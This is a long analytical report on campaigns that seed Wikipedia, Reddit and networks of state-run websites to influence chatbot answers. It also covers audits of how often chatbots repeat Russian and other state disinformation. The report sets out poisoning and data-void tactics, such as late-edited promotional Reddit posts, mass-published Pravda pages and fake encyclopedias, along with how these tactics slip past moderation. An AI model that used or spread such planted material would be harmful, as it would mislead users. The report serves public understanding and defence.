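Anyone can count the edits that real campaigns leave, but finding out whether they changed what chatbots told people is much harder. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together 79% of the total. English Wikipedia had 133.

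The count doesn't show who added the links or why. Pravda sites republish other outlets' news, so an editor looking for a source on a regional election could cite one without knowing what it was. Many of the links on Russian Wikipedia were sources for biographies and articles on local politics. Articles on Ukrainian Wikipedia cited them to document Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to want.

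DFRLab sees signs of coordination in the similar biographies that appear in several languages. But translators usually copy an article's references along with its text, which could produce the same pattern. Even without coordination, the links can do harm because they may let material from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik into articles despite the restrictions on citing those outlets directly.

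The investigators also found that 153 Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, referred to Pravda sites. Most mentioned the sites to debunk them, so the total is not a count of successful propaganda. About 70 notes called something fake or fabricated, and about 90 linked to credible sources.

CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* says that the network "aims (and succeeds)" at polluting language models and Wikipedia, but the evidence that it affects language models through Wikipedia is thin. In what it calls a simple test, the team asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's content. The chatbots repeated material from Pravda sites, and none warned users about the source. They could have found those sites through ordinary web searches, so the test doesn't show that the Wikipedia links made any difference.

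### Paid and political editing

Public-relations firms edit Wikipedia for clients, including governments. An investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism alleges that the London firm Portland Communications arranged covert edits on behalf of Qatar, according to the Jerusalem Post. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* says the Bureau identified 26 sockpuppets, which are accounts run by one person posing as several. Wikipedia eventually banned the network on suspicion of paid editing.

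Some of those edits removed criticism and independent evaluations from the article on AGRA, an organisation that promotes industrial farming in Africa. Wikipedia's editors reverted them after the network was exposed. Deletions like these may be harder for an AI system to detect than planted claims, because every remaining sentence can be true. WARP's simulation only added text, so it doesn't estimate how well deletions work.

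Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that small edits make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". Their subtlety also makes them hard to attribute. In May 2026, The Cipher Brief's *Wikipedia editors influence global narratives* described one anonymous account's edits about Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster. The account removed the label "state media" in June 2024, arguing that partial government funding didn't justify it. In September 2025, it reverted an editor who wanted to call the broadcaster "essentially state media".

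Those arguments could come from an editor acting for Qatar or from one who simply believed them. Wikipedia's edit history shows what the account changed but not whether anyone paid for the edits. A government can avoid arguments with other editors by running its own copy of the encyclopedia, like the Russian one described in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025).

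The most direct attempt to connect coordinated Wikipedia edits to a language model's output concerns animal welfare and examines training, not retrieval. A volunteer group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits on 115 pages, adding sourced claims. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) estimated how much each text had influenced two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. One of the three researchers belongs to the group.

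For questions about animal welfare, sections the group had edited made up 68% of the texts with the most influence on the 8B model. For other questions about the same subjects, the figure was 52%, no different from chance. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 1B model with the training data in five different orders, and each time the ten most influential texts for animal-welfare questions were all the group's edits.

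Brazilek and colleagues say that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle these topics. Their method estimates which texts contributed to a model's output, and text about animal welfare will naturally contribute more to answers about animal welfare. The result doesn't show that a released chatbot now gives different advice. The edits were openly sourced, so the study isn't evidence about how well false edits would work.

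### Covert promotion on Reddit

Several advertising executives told the *Financial Times* they were posting on Reddit to make their ads more likely to appear in chatbots' answers, according to 9to5Mac (2025). 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that by 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large forum about supplements and experimental drugs, were complaining that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had swamped it for the same purpose.

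One of the moderators told 404 Media about a thread in which someone, apparently an ordinary user, posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After the thread had attracted comments, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believes the app's makers were behind the thread and used bots to write some of the comments. Adding the advertisement late helps a seller because moderators who check the thread when it first appears will find nothing to remove.

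These accounts are good evidence that companies post covertly and want to influence chatbots, but much weaker evidence that the posts work. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the r/biohackers campaign distorts AI-generated answers, but its text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and adds no measurement. The 10% result for the invented supplement is better evidence, though it comes from a simulation with one agent and an old model.

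### How long bad edits last

Wikipedia's main protection is that anyone can revert an edit. Administrators can also protect a page so that only established accounts can change it, and a blacklist stops people from saving edits that link to listed websites. The blacklist doesn't stop a false claim that has no link, and it needs a new entry whenever a propagandist opens a new site. DFRLab counted links to 162 different Pravda sites.

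Carlini and colleagues report that vandalism on English Wikipedia takes about two and a half hours to detect on average, but that average includes only edits that somebody caught. On Chinese Wikipedia, a single editor fabricated hundreds of articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. Zhang and colleagues cite these articles, now known as the Zhemao hoaxes, as a warning about moderation.

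An attacker's cost per affected answer depends mostly on how long the planted text survives. Crude vandalism is therefore poor value, but a plausible claim on an obscure page can be excellent value if people ask about the subject.

Smaller Wikipedia language editions have fewer editors to notice a planted claim. DFRLab found 28 Pravda links on Bashkir Wikipedia, the same number as on French Wikipedia, which is many times larger. But fewer chatbot users may see pages from smaller editions, partly because ChatGPT often searches only in English even when asked a question in another language, as it did with questions in Chinese.

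Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive on Reddit. They cite research showing that well-organised communities there do more to correct misinformation, while others consistently upvote unreliable content. Even a careful moderator may see no clear reason to remove a planted comment. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that planted text is hard to distinguish from a real user's comment, and a forum about restaurants can't ban people from recommending restaurants.

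Reddit itself looks for suspicious accounts and voting patterns. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the company says it catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancels nearly two million fake votes. It also says users saw 20% less spam in the first three months of 2026 than in the previous three. These figures can't include promotion that both its software and its users mistook for genuine advice.

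### How moderators responded

In late May 2026, the r/biohackers moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, as PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports. Members can still discuss both in weekly megathreads, which collect all posts on a topic in one place, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). The moderators blamed companies' attempts to influence AI search, growing interest in peptides, and a flood of AI-written posts.

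The ban makes it harder to start a thread whose title matches a question that people ask chatbots. A weekly megathread covers many questions, and a new one soon replaces it, so it is probably a poorer match for any single search. But WARP works by adding text to threads that already rank high, and a ban on new posts doesn't remove those, so moderators would also have to lock them or keep watching them. The ban also prevents members with honest questions from starting their own threads.

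Reddit told 404 Media that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. 9to5Mac reports that the company has also considered World ID, which identifies people by scanning their eyes. Such checks could make large networks of bots more expensive to run, but they wouldn't stop a marketer who types each comment by hand.

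## State-run networks of seeded websites

A government can keep its version of events online by setting up its own seeded domains, sometimes hundreds of them. Moderators can delete a Reddit comment or a Wikipedia edit, but they can't remove pages from a website the government owns. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin sites whose pages turned up in Common Crawl. The network has no connection with the Russian news outlets called *Pravda*.

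### From one Telegram post to dozens of websites

VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign online interference, exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). According to the report, the sites copy all their content from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS, and the websites of local authorities. The operators choose different sources for each country. One Telegram channel that supplied the French site had only 474 subscribers.

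Software then translates the text, apparently without anyone checking it. One article on the French site called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column". The American Sunlight Project, a US group that tracks disinformation, reports in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the site aimed at Taiwan spelled the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", as in Russian.

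Publication is automatic too. In 2023, the first five sites for Western readers published 152,464 articles in less than three months. The same article can appear on many sites, and the American Sunlight Project found identical pages on the sites for North Korea and Syria. By early 2025, most of the non-English sites also had an English version. The English versions may influence chatbots more than the others, since ChatGPT often searches in English.

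At first each site had its own domain. The operators later moved most of the sites to subdomains, which are separate addresses under one parent domain. The owner of a domain can add subdomains without registering anything new, so a site for another country costs almost nothing. But a search engine or AI company can block all the subdomains at once by blocking the parent domain.

Links from elsewhere help search engines and readers find the pages. The sites link to their own Telegram channels, and VIGINUM found that 304 automated X accounts tied to the Doppelgänger operation had shared six of the network's articles. In December 2023, a Wikipedia user linked to two of the French site's articles in an entry about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the entry appeared. The network also gives crawlers a complete directory of its pages.

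Publishing so many articles helps most with narrow searches. When VIGINUM searched for broad phrases such as "Russia War", the French site did not appear among the first results, but it was the top Google result for "leader palestine syndicate", a more specific search about current events. Few people type any one such phrase, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can match many of these phrases, each of which may be a small data void. The network also responds quickly to events. On the day after the January 2025 air crash in Washington, 20 of 100 articles that the American Sunlight Project sampled from the US site were about the crash, and the site for Syria went up shortly after the Assad government fell.

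### Who runs the network and who reads it

VIGINUM sorted the 193 sites it found into three groups by age, design and target.

| Group | Created | Sites | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news portals | 2013–2023 | 147 | Towns and regions in Russia and Ukraine |
| Sites named after Ukrainian cities | April–December 2022 | 41 | Russian speakers in Ukraine |
| Pravda sites | 2023 | 5 | Western countries that support Ukraine |

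In the second part of its report, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a small web-development company in Crimea run by Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's name appeared at the foot of some of the oldest sites. The investigators suspected that the company was working for a client but could not identify the client. They noted similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence.

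The European Union has since sanctioned TigerWeb, and its sanctions list describes the company as the network's operator, according to OpenSanctions' *Tigerweb*. Calling the network state-run is therefore reasonable, but the published evidence that TigerWeb is the contractor is much stronger than the evidence of who pays it.

A year after VIGINUM's report, the American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and subdomains in the network, but many redirect to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. To estimate the network's output, the group counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and found an average of 213.4 per site. At that rate, the 97 sites would publish about 3.8 million articles a year. The group's published figure is "more than 3.6 million".

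The estimate is rough. The Serbian-language site produced 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different choice of ten sites could have given a very different total. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The researchers therefore believe their figure is too low. However, the total counts every copy and translation as a separate article.

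The 3.6 million figure that people still quote may no longer reflect the network's output. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports on an analysis of the network's German site by the German broadcaster NDR. The site published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but averaged 100 a day in June 2026.

Very few people read any of this. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the 67 Telegram channels that the American Sunlight Project checked had eight subscribers or fewer. The five older European sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, which is still a tiny audience for so many articles.

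### Were chatbots the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project argued that the Pravda sites can't be meant mainly for people, because they have no search function, broken scrolling and overlapping pictures. It concluded that their likeliest audience is software that collects text, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material aimed at that software. It also pointed out that the sites date from 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

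The timing of the Pravda sites doesn't establish that they were built to influence chatbots. VIGINUM found that they closely resemble the network's sites for Ukrainian cities, which began in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Shevchenko had been building news portals in bulk since 2013, including 25 on a single day that December, so he didn't get the idea from chatbots, though he may have seen them as a new use for it. VIGINUM's account of the network's aims doesn't mention chatbots.

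Such sites also have uses unrelated to AI. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) suggests that the operators want to reach more people and get round sanctions on Russian media. Republishing does get round the sanctions. In a study of search results in the European Union, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found copies or near-copies of RT articles on 316 domains. Search optimisation and a directory of pages help people find the sites through Google as much as through a chatbot.

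The sites may also be poor because nobody cared whether they worked. If TigerWeb's client pays by the number of sites or articles, the company has little reason to fix the scrolling. How TigerWeb gets paid is unknown, but payment by volume would explain the high output and the lack of readers just as well.

The American Sunlight Project said the network "may have been" built for language models. It also offered two other motives that could be true at the same time, both of which involve repeatedly exposing people to the same claims. Others have been more definite. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), reporting on work by the company NewsGuard, stated that the network aims to influence chatbots "rather than directly sway people". By April 2026, DFRLab considered the network "almost certainly" intended to shape models' responses.

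The public evidence about the operators' intentions does not fully support this increase in certainty. Reaching AI systems is probably one of the operators' aims by now, if only because researchers and journalists have spent two years reporting that it works. It is much less clear that the network was designed for that purpose.

AI assistants may rarely cite a site even if it was created to influence them. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a 2026 study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. The study examined answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Of 4,531 citations to sources linked to hostile states, only 44 were to the Pravda network. The assistants cited Russia's foreign ministry, its state broadcaster Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far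 more often.

### Project 2026

Leaked files from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, are much better evidence of intent. The Moscow firm is under US, UK and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files that Bloomberg News reviewed. They date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include chats, screenshots and proposals, one of which is called Project 2026.

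The planners wanted to control the reference works that people and AI systems consult. For Armenia, they proposed copying Wikipedia, watching which pages attracted the most readers, and adding their own claims to those pages. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. They planned to host the site in Turkey to conceal its origin and expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

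A planning document for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages already created. It sets a target of 100 edited articles a month, to be used to "train" six AI platforms a month. The meaning of "train" is unclear here, since an outside firm can't train ChatGPT or Gemini. The planners may have meant publishing pages for crawlers to collect, or they may have chosen the word to impress a client.

The agency also planned news outlets and fake think tanks. A site called the "World Center for Strategic Studies" rewrote work from real institutions to suit the Kremlin. It falsely summarised a paper presented at a French research institute as showing that Europe faced an economic and political crisis. Others have also posed as think tanks. In August 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel under the names of real researchers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans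 pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

The files appear to be genuine. Most carry no logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the content and style matched earlier leaks from the agency. The reporters also used old domain records, which are hard to fake, to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. Almost all shared one internet address in Russia.

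Bloomberg found three Armenian sites with pages copied from Wikipedia. The entry on the Armenian diaspora left out the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Other websites, run by a group that an agency brochure names as a partner, credited one of the copies as the source of pictures freely available elsewhere. These credits make the fake encyclopedia look like a source that others rely on.

The three sites went up in January and the Armenian proposal dates from mid-April, so the proposal may describe work that had already begun, or someone else may have built the sites. Their hosting company suspended them on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election. The prime minister, whom Russian operators had been attacking, won decisively.

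The leak shows that a Kremlin contractor explicitly planned to influence AI systems by publishing web pages, but it doesn't show whether the plan worked. The targets measure work done, such as articles edited and platforms "trained", and Baker and Bengani report no chatbot answer that changed as a result. They also don't connect the agency with TigerWeb, so the files don't establish what the Pravda network was for.

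The agency also has good reason to exaggerate its work. It credited one false story, about Volodymyr Zelensky buying flats in Dubai for his mother, with 86 million views. By its own count, 10 million of those came from posts by 19 people it called "project contractors". Views are a poor measure of persuasion, since they include people who scrolled past the story or didn't take it seriously. The German figure of 200,000 pages is believable, given what TigerWeb's software can do, but outsiders can't check it because the document lists no websites.

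Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia seldom last because they lack the editors to keep them current. That would matter less to an operation that needs its pages only until an election. Ruwiki, the openly Russian copy, also serves as a source for AI assistants, which doesn't require many editors. Assistants in the NATO study cited it more often than Pravda.

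### Storm-1516

The Dubai story came from a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Storm-1516 invents scandals and makes it look as though several sources have reported them, whereas the Pravda network copies existing material.

Some of Storm-1516's stories begin with a staged witness who claims on video to have seen the wrongdoing or worked for the accused, and others begin with a forged official announcement. In November 2025, Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau announced a real investigation into the embezzlement of $100 million. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025), Storm-1516 quickly produced a video in the bureau's style claiming that investigators had found $14 million in cash and foreign passports for Zelensky. People were already searching for details of the case, and few reliable ones were available.

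Storm-1516 then publishes the story as news on its own websites. It has hundreds, with names like those of local newspapers, such as the London Crier. Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025) reports that the security company Recorded Future (2025) counted more than 200 new sites in 2025. Recorded Future lists sites aimed at US, French and Canadian readers. The network has ties to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia.

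Paid accounts and sympathetic influencers then spread the article on social media. The forged anti-corruption video reached 4 million views across 4,300 posts.

At the last stage, people outside the operation repeat the claim, either because they believe it or to deny it. When Storm-1516 claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France, he had to refute it publicly, which participants in a leaked Social Design Agency chat treated as a success. A prime minister's denial is news, so established outlets may report the accusation too.

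An AI system that searches for the story may then find a newspaper-like article, posts that repeat it and genuine reports of the denial. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agreement between differently named sites persuaded models far more often than a single page did. But the denial also gives the system reliable pages that contradict the claim, as happened with the Apollo-9, so the attack probably works best before the target responds.

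### Chinese public-relations firms

Glassbridge, the Chinese network whose pages DFRLab looked for in Common Crawl, also republishes state media, but there is less reason to think it was built for AI systems. Common Crawl saved many Glassbridge pages without their text, and anyone designing a site for crawlers would probably check that they could read it.

### Contracts on the public record

Some governments openly pay for similar websites. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do publicity or political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and label what they distribute.

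Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 to work for Israel. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the contract came through the advertising group Havas and was worth $6 million through the end of that year. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* quotes the contract filed with the Justice Department, under which the money must pay for websites and content "to deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations". No comparable written commitment to influence AI answers has come to light for the Pravda network.

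The wording leaves unclear how Clock Tower X would do this, and the $6 million was not all for chatbots. Responsible Statecraft reports that at least 80% of the content was to be tailored to young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a target of 50 million impressions a month. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* reports that the contract later grew, and Drop Site puts its value at $46.5 million. It is not clear how much of that paid for websites.

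Drop Site also asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites, as its top source. This shows that a search can return the site, but not that the site changed the answer. Showing that would require asking the same question with Allyvia blocked.

A second contract is harder to interpret. On 7 August 2026, the Justice Department received a filing from Piro, Inc., an American advertising firm working through Havas for Israel's government advertising agency. The filing contains the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), an article about prejudice in chatbots' output, especially antisemitism. The article does not discuss influencing chatbots, so the filing alone is not evidence of an attempt to do so.

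404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the Hanover Institute published more than 100 articles in its first month, with questions as headlines, and that its website has a file that makes it easier for language models to read. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which it says identifies and strengthens the sources that shape AI answers. Havas paid Piro through two invoices, for $900,000 and $100,000, but the services that 404 Media quotes from the larger one don't mention chatbots. The website and Piro's business make it reasonable to infer that the purpose is to influence AI answers, but Piro, unlike Clock Tower X, hasn't declared this in the documents that 404 Media describes.

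### Hidden sponsors and visible ones

A campaign is covert if it hides who is behind it. Storm-1516's newspapers and the Social Design Agency's encyclopedias depend on readers not knowing who runs them. The Clock Tower X and Hanover sites all state at the bottom of the page that the material comes from a firm working for Israel, so a reader who scrolls down can take that into account. Treating disclosed and covert campaigns as the same would make ordinary government advocacy look like fraud.

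But a label protects only people who see it, and an AI summary can easily omit it. In the NATO study, 773 answers drew on certain Russian state media, but only 42 named such a source in the main text. If assistants treat registered American sites the same way, users will rarely see a site's disclosure, even when it satisfies the law.

Declared material can mislead too. The Hanover article opens with the claim that attempts to draw biased content from six models succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, "averaging 75.7%". That average covers eight kinds of bias, but the range covers only antisemitic content, for which the six rates average about 51%. None of the figures is invented, but a chatbot that repeated the sentence would badly mislead its user.

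A covert site may publish plenty of accurate news. VIGINUM found that the network's older Russian portals mostly covered sports, festivals and local institutions. This material makes a site look normal and can keep search engines crawling it.

### What a state adds

A private company or a determined individual could use most of these techniques. TigerWeb is a small firm, and in November 2018 it registered 30 sites in a few minutes. The American Sunlight Project warns that others could easily copy the model. There is no reliable figure for the Pravda network's cost, but the software probably costs little to run once written.

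A state already has much of the material such a network needs. Russia's news agencies, ministries and broadcasters produce new text every day in several languages, so TigerWeb only has to copy it, while a private attacker would have to write or generate the articles. The Pravda network covers nearly every country in Europe and has sites in languages with as few speakers as Basque. The Basque site had nothing about the Basque Country when the American Sunlight Project examined it, which suggests that the operators added languages because they could.

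A state can also protect its contractors. Within weeks of VIGINUM's report, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) found that the network had expanded. The EU sanctioned Shevchenko in July 2025, but the German site was still publishing almost a year later. Hosting in Russia lets a site stay online despite sanctions, but it also reveals the site's origin. Using a foreign hosting company concealed the Armenian encyclopedias' origin better, though that company could shut them down.

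In the earlier cost calculation, this protection raises *T*, the time a page stays online. A government can then get some effect even from pages with a very small chance of retrieval, because they can remain available for years until somebody asks a relevant question.

Finally, a state can keep paying for a campaign that mostly fails. A fraudster whose pages attract no victims soon runs out of money, and a company can cancel a GEO package that doesn't raise sales. A propaganda ministry has no sales figures to check, and its contractors report page counts and views instead. The Pravda network's operators kept adding countries even though its US site had about 30 visits a day.

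## How often chatbots repeat state disinformation

In published audits, chatbots have repeated state-backed falsehoods in 5% to about 70% of their answers. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions the auditors asked and the kinds of answers they counted. The auditors were looking for failures, so they asked about false claims far more often than ordinary users do. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often chatbots pass on propaganda in everyday conversations.

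The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In March 2025, it tested ten chatbots on 15 claims from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Manchester and Bern. Four separate instances of each chatbot answered every question in each city, giving 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

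In *GEO for Geopolitics* (July 2026), the British think tank Demos examined a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, created this fake human-rights organisation, which the US and the EU have sanctioned. The researchers, Miller, Perry and Devine, took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, asked five models about them in English, French and German, and coded 3,000 answers.

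Also in July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six consumer chatbots on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The highest repetition rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), for which the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media hardly mention.

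The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, counted citations instead of false answers in FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026).

| Audit | Date | Questions and systems | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, ten chatbots | Answers repeating the claim | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 questions, four chatbots | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
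| FDD | October–November 2025 | About 180 questions, three models | Answers citing state-aligned media | 57% |
| Miller and colleagues | Published July 2026 | 50 claims, five models | Answers serving the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| NPR | July 2026 | 30 questions, six chatbots | Answers that didn't fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
| GDI | Published October 2026 | Questions on data voids, two models | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

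### What counts as repeating a claim

The rates in GDI's results depend heavily on whether an answer that repeats a claim but flags or contradicts it is counted. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Out of all 128 answers, Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%.

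Among other questions, GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found reports only in Russian state media and no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating disinformation, although a careful journalist might have written something similar.

NewsGuard's own early data shows a smaller effect of the same kind. BHRRC's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises a 2024 audit in which 152 of 570 answers contained false Russian narratives and another 29 repeated them with a disclaimer. The rate is 27% without the answers that carried disclaimers and 32% with them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the March 2025 audit mixed claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation.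 NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, so outsiders can't recalculate the 33% figure.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test when asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links.

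In the Demos study, the 16.6% covers answers that endorsed the foundation's claims or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claims. It would be misleading to add the first two figures and say that nearly half the answers spread propaganda, because an answer can fail to mention the sanctions without endorsing the source's claims.

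### Leading questions and obscure claims

A leading question assumes that the false claim is true. NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. NewsGuard uses innocent prompts, leading prompts and malign prompts that imitate someone trying to produce disinformation. According to flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had worded its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question.

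People who have already seen a false story may well ask leading questions about it, so auditors have reason to include such questions. But the share of leading questions affects the average. If a chatbot repeated a claim in 10% of neutral tests and 40% of leading ones, the average would be 25% in an audit with equal numbers of each and 30% in an audit with two leading questions for every neutral one.

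The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked chatbots more than 300 questions about Ukraine in five languages. About one in five answers contained Russian propaganda, and Russian sources appeared more often when the question was biased or malicious.

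Alyukov and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on how obscure the claim was. They used three groups of questions, each of which the chatbots answered 32 times.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Specific claims matching Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

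The pattern is clear, but it comes from only 13 questions. Asking each one 32 times measures the chatbots' consistency but provides little evidence of how they would handle other claims.

Obscurity can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13%. Other possible causes include the coding rules, the other six chatbots and the ten claims that Alyukov and colleagues left out.

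### Which model and which product

Demos tested several models that were small or no longer current, including GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. GPT-4.1 mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to its troops. Mistral Small supported a claim that Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining was draining the power grid.

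OpenAI replied that it had retired the model, which had been available only to developers through its API, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said the study used raw models, which leave the prompts and settings to the user, unlike its product Vibe Work, which has built-in reasoning and context scanning. OpenAI also says in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them and filters harmful content.

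These are fair reasons not to apply the 16.6% figure to ChatGPT or to Mistral's finished product. But companies build their own services on API models, and their customers may never learn which model they are using. Consumer products don't necessarily do better, either. The six chatbots NPR tested failed to fully debunk about a quarter of the claims, although NPR coded the answers more strictly than Demos did and used different claims.

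NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results. Overall, they debunked false claims most of the time, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's AI Overviews usually succeeded, while Bing's summaries usually failed. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. A company can address the specific failures found in an audit this way without improving its answers to similar questions.

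Product changes can unexpectedly raise or lower how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news in 35% of tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes in the chatbots, which declined fewer questions and had gained access to the web.

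The first change can raise the rate even if the chatbot's answers are no less accurate. Suppose a chatbot declines 40 of 100 questions and repeats a false claim in 18 of the 60 it answers. If it later answers all 100 with the same accuracy, it will repeat a false claim in 30 of them, raising the rate from 18% to 30%.

Another NewsGuard audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), counted refusals as failures and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. A chatbot that refused every question would therefore score 100% in this series and 0% in the other NewsGuard series.

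Averages also hide large differences between chatbots. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%. Perplexity repeated almost half, though it had debunked every claim a year earlier. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers.

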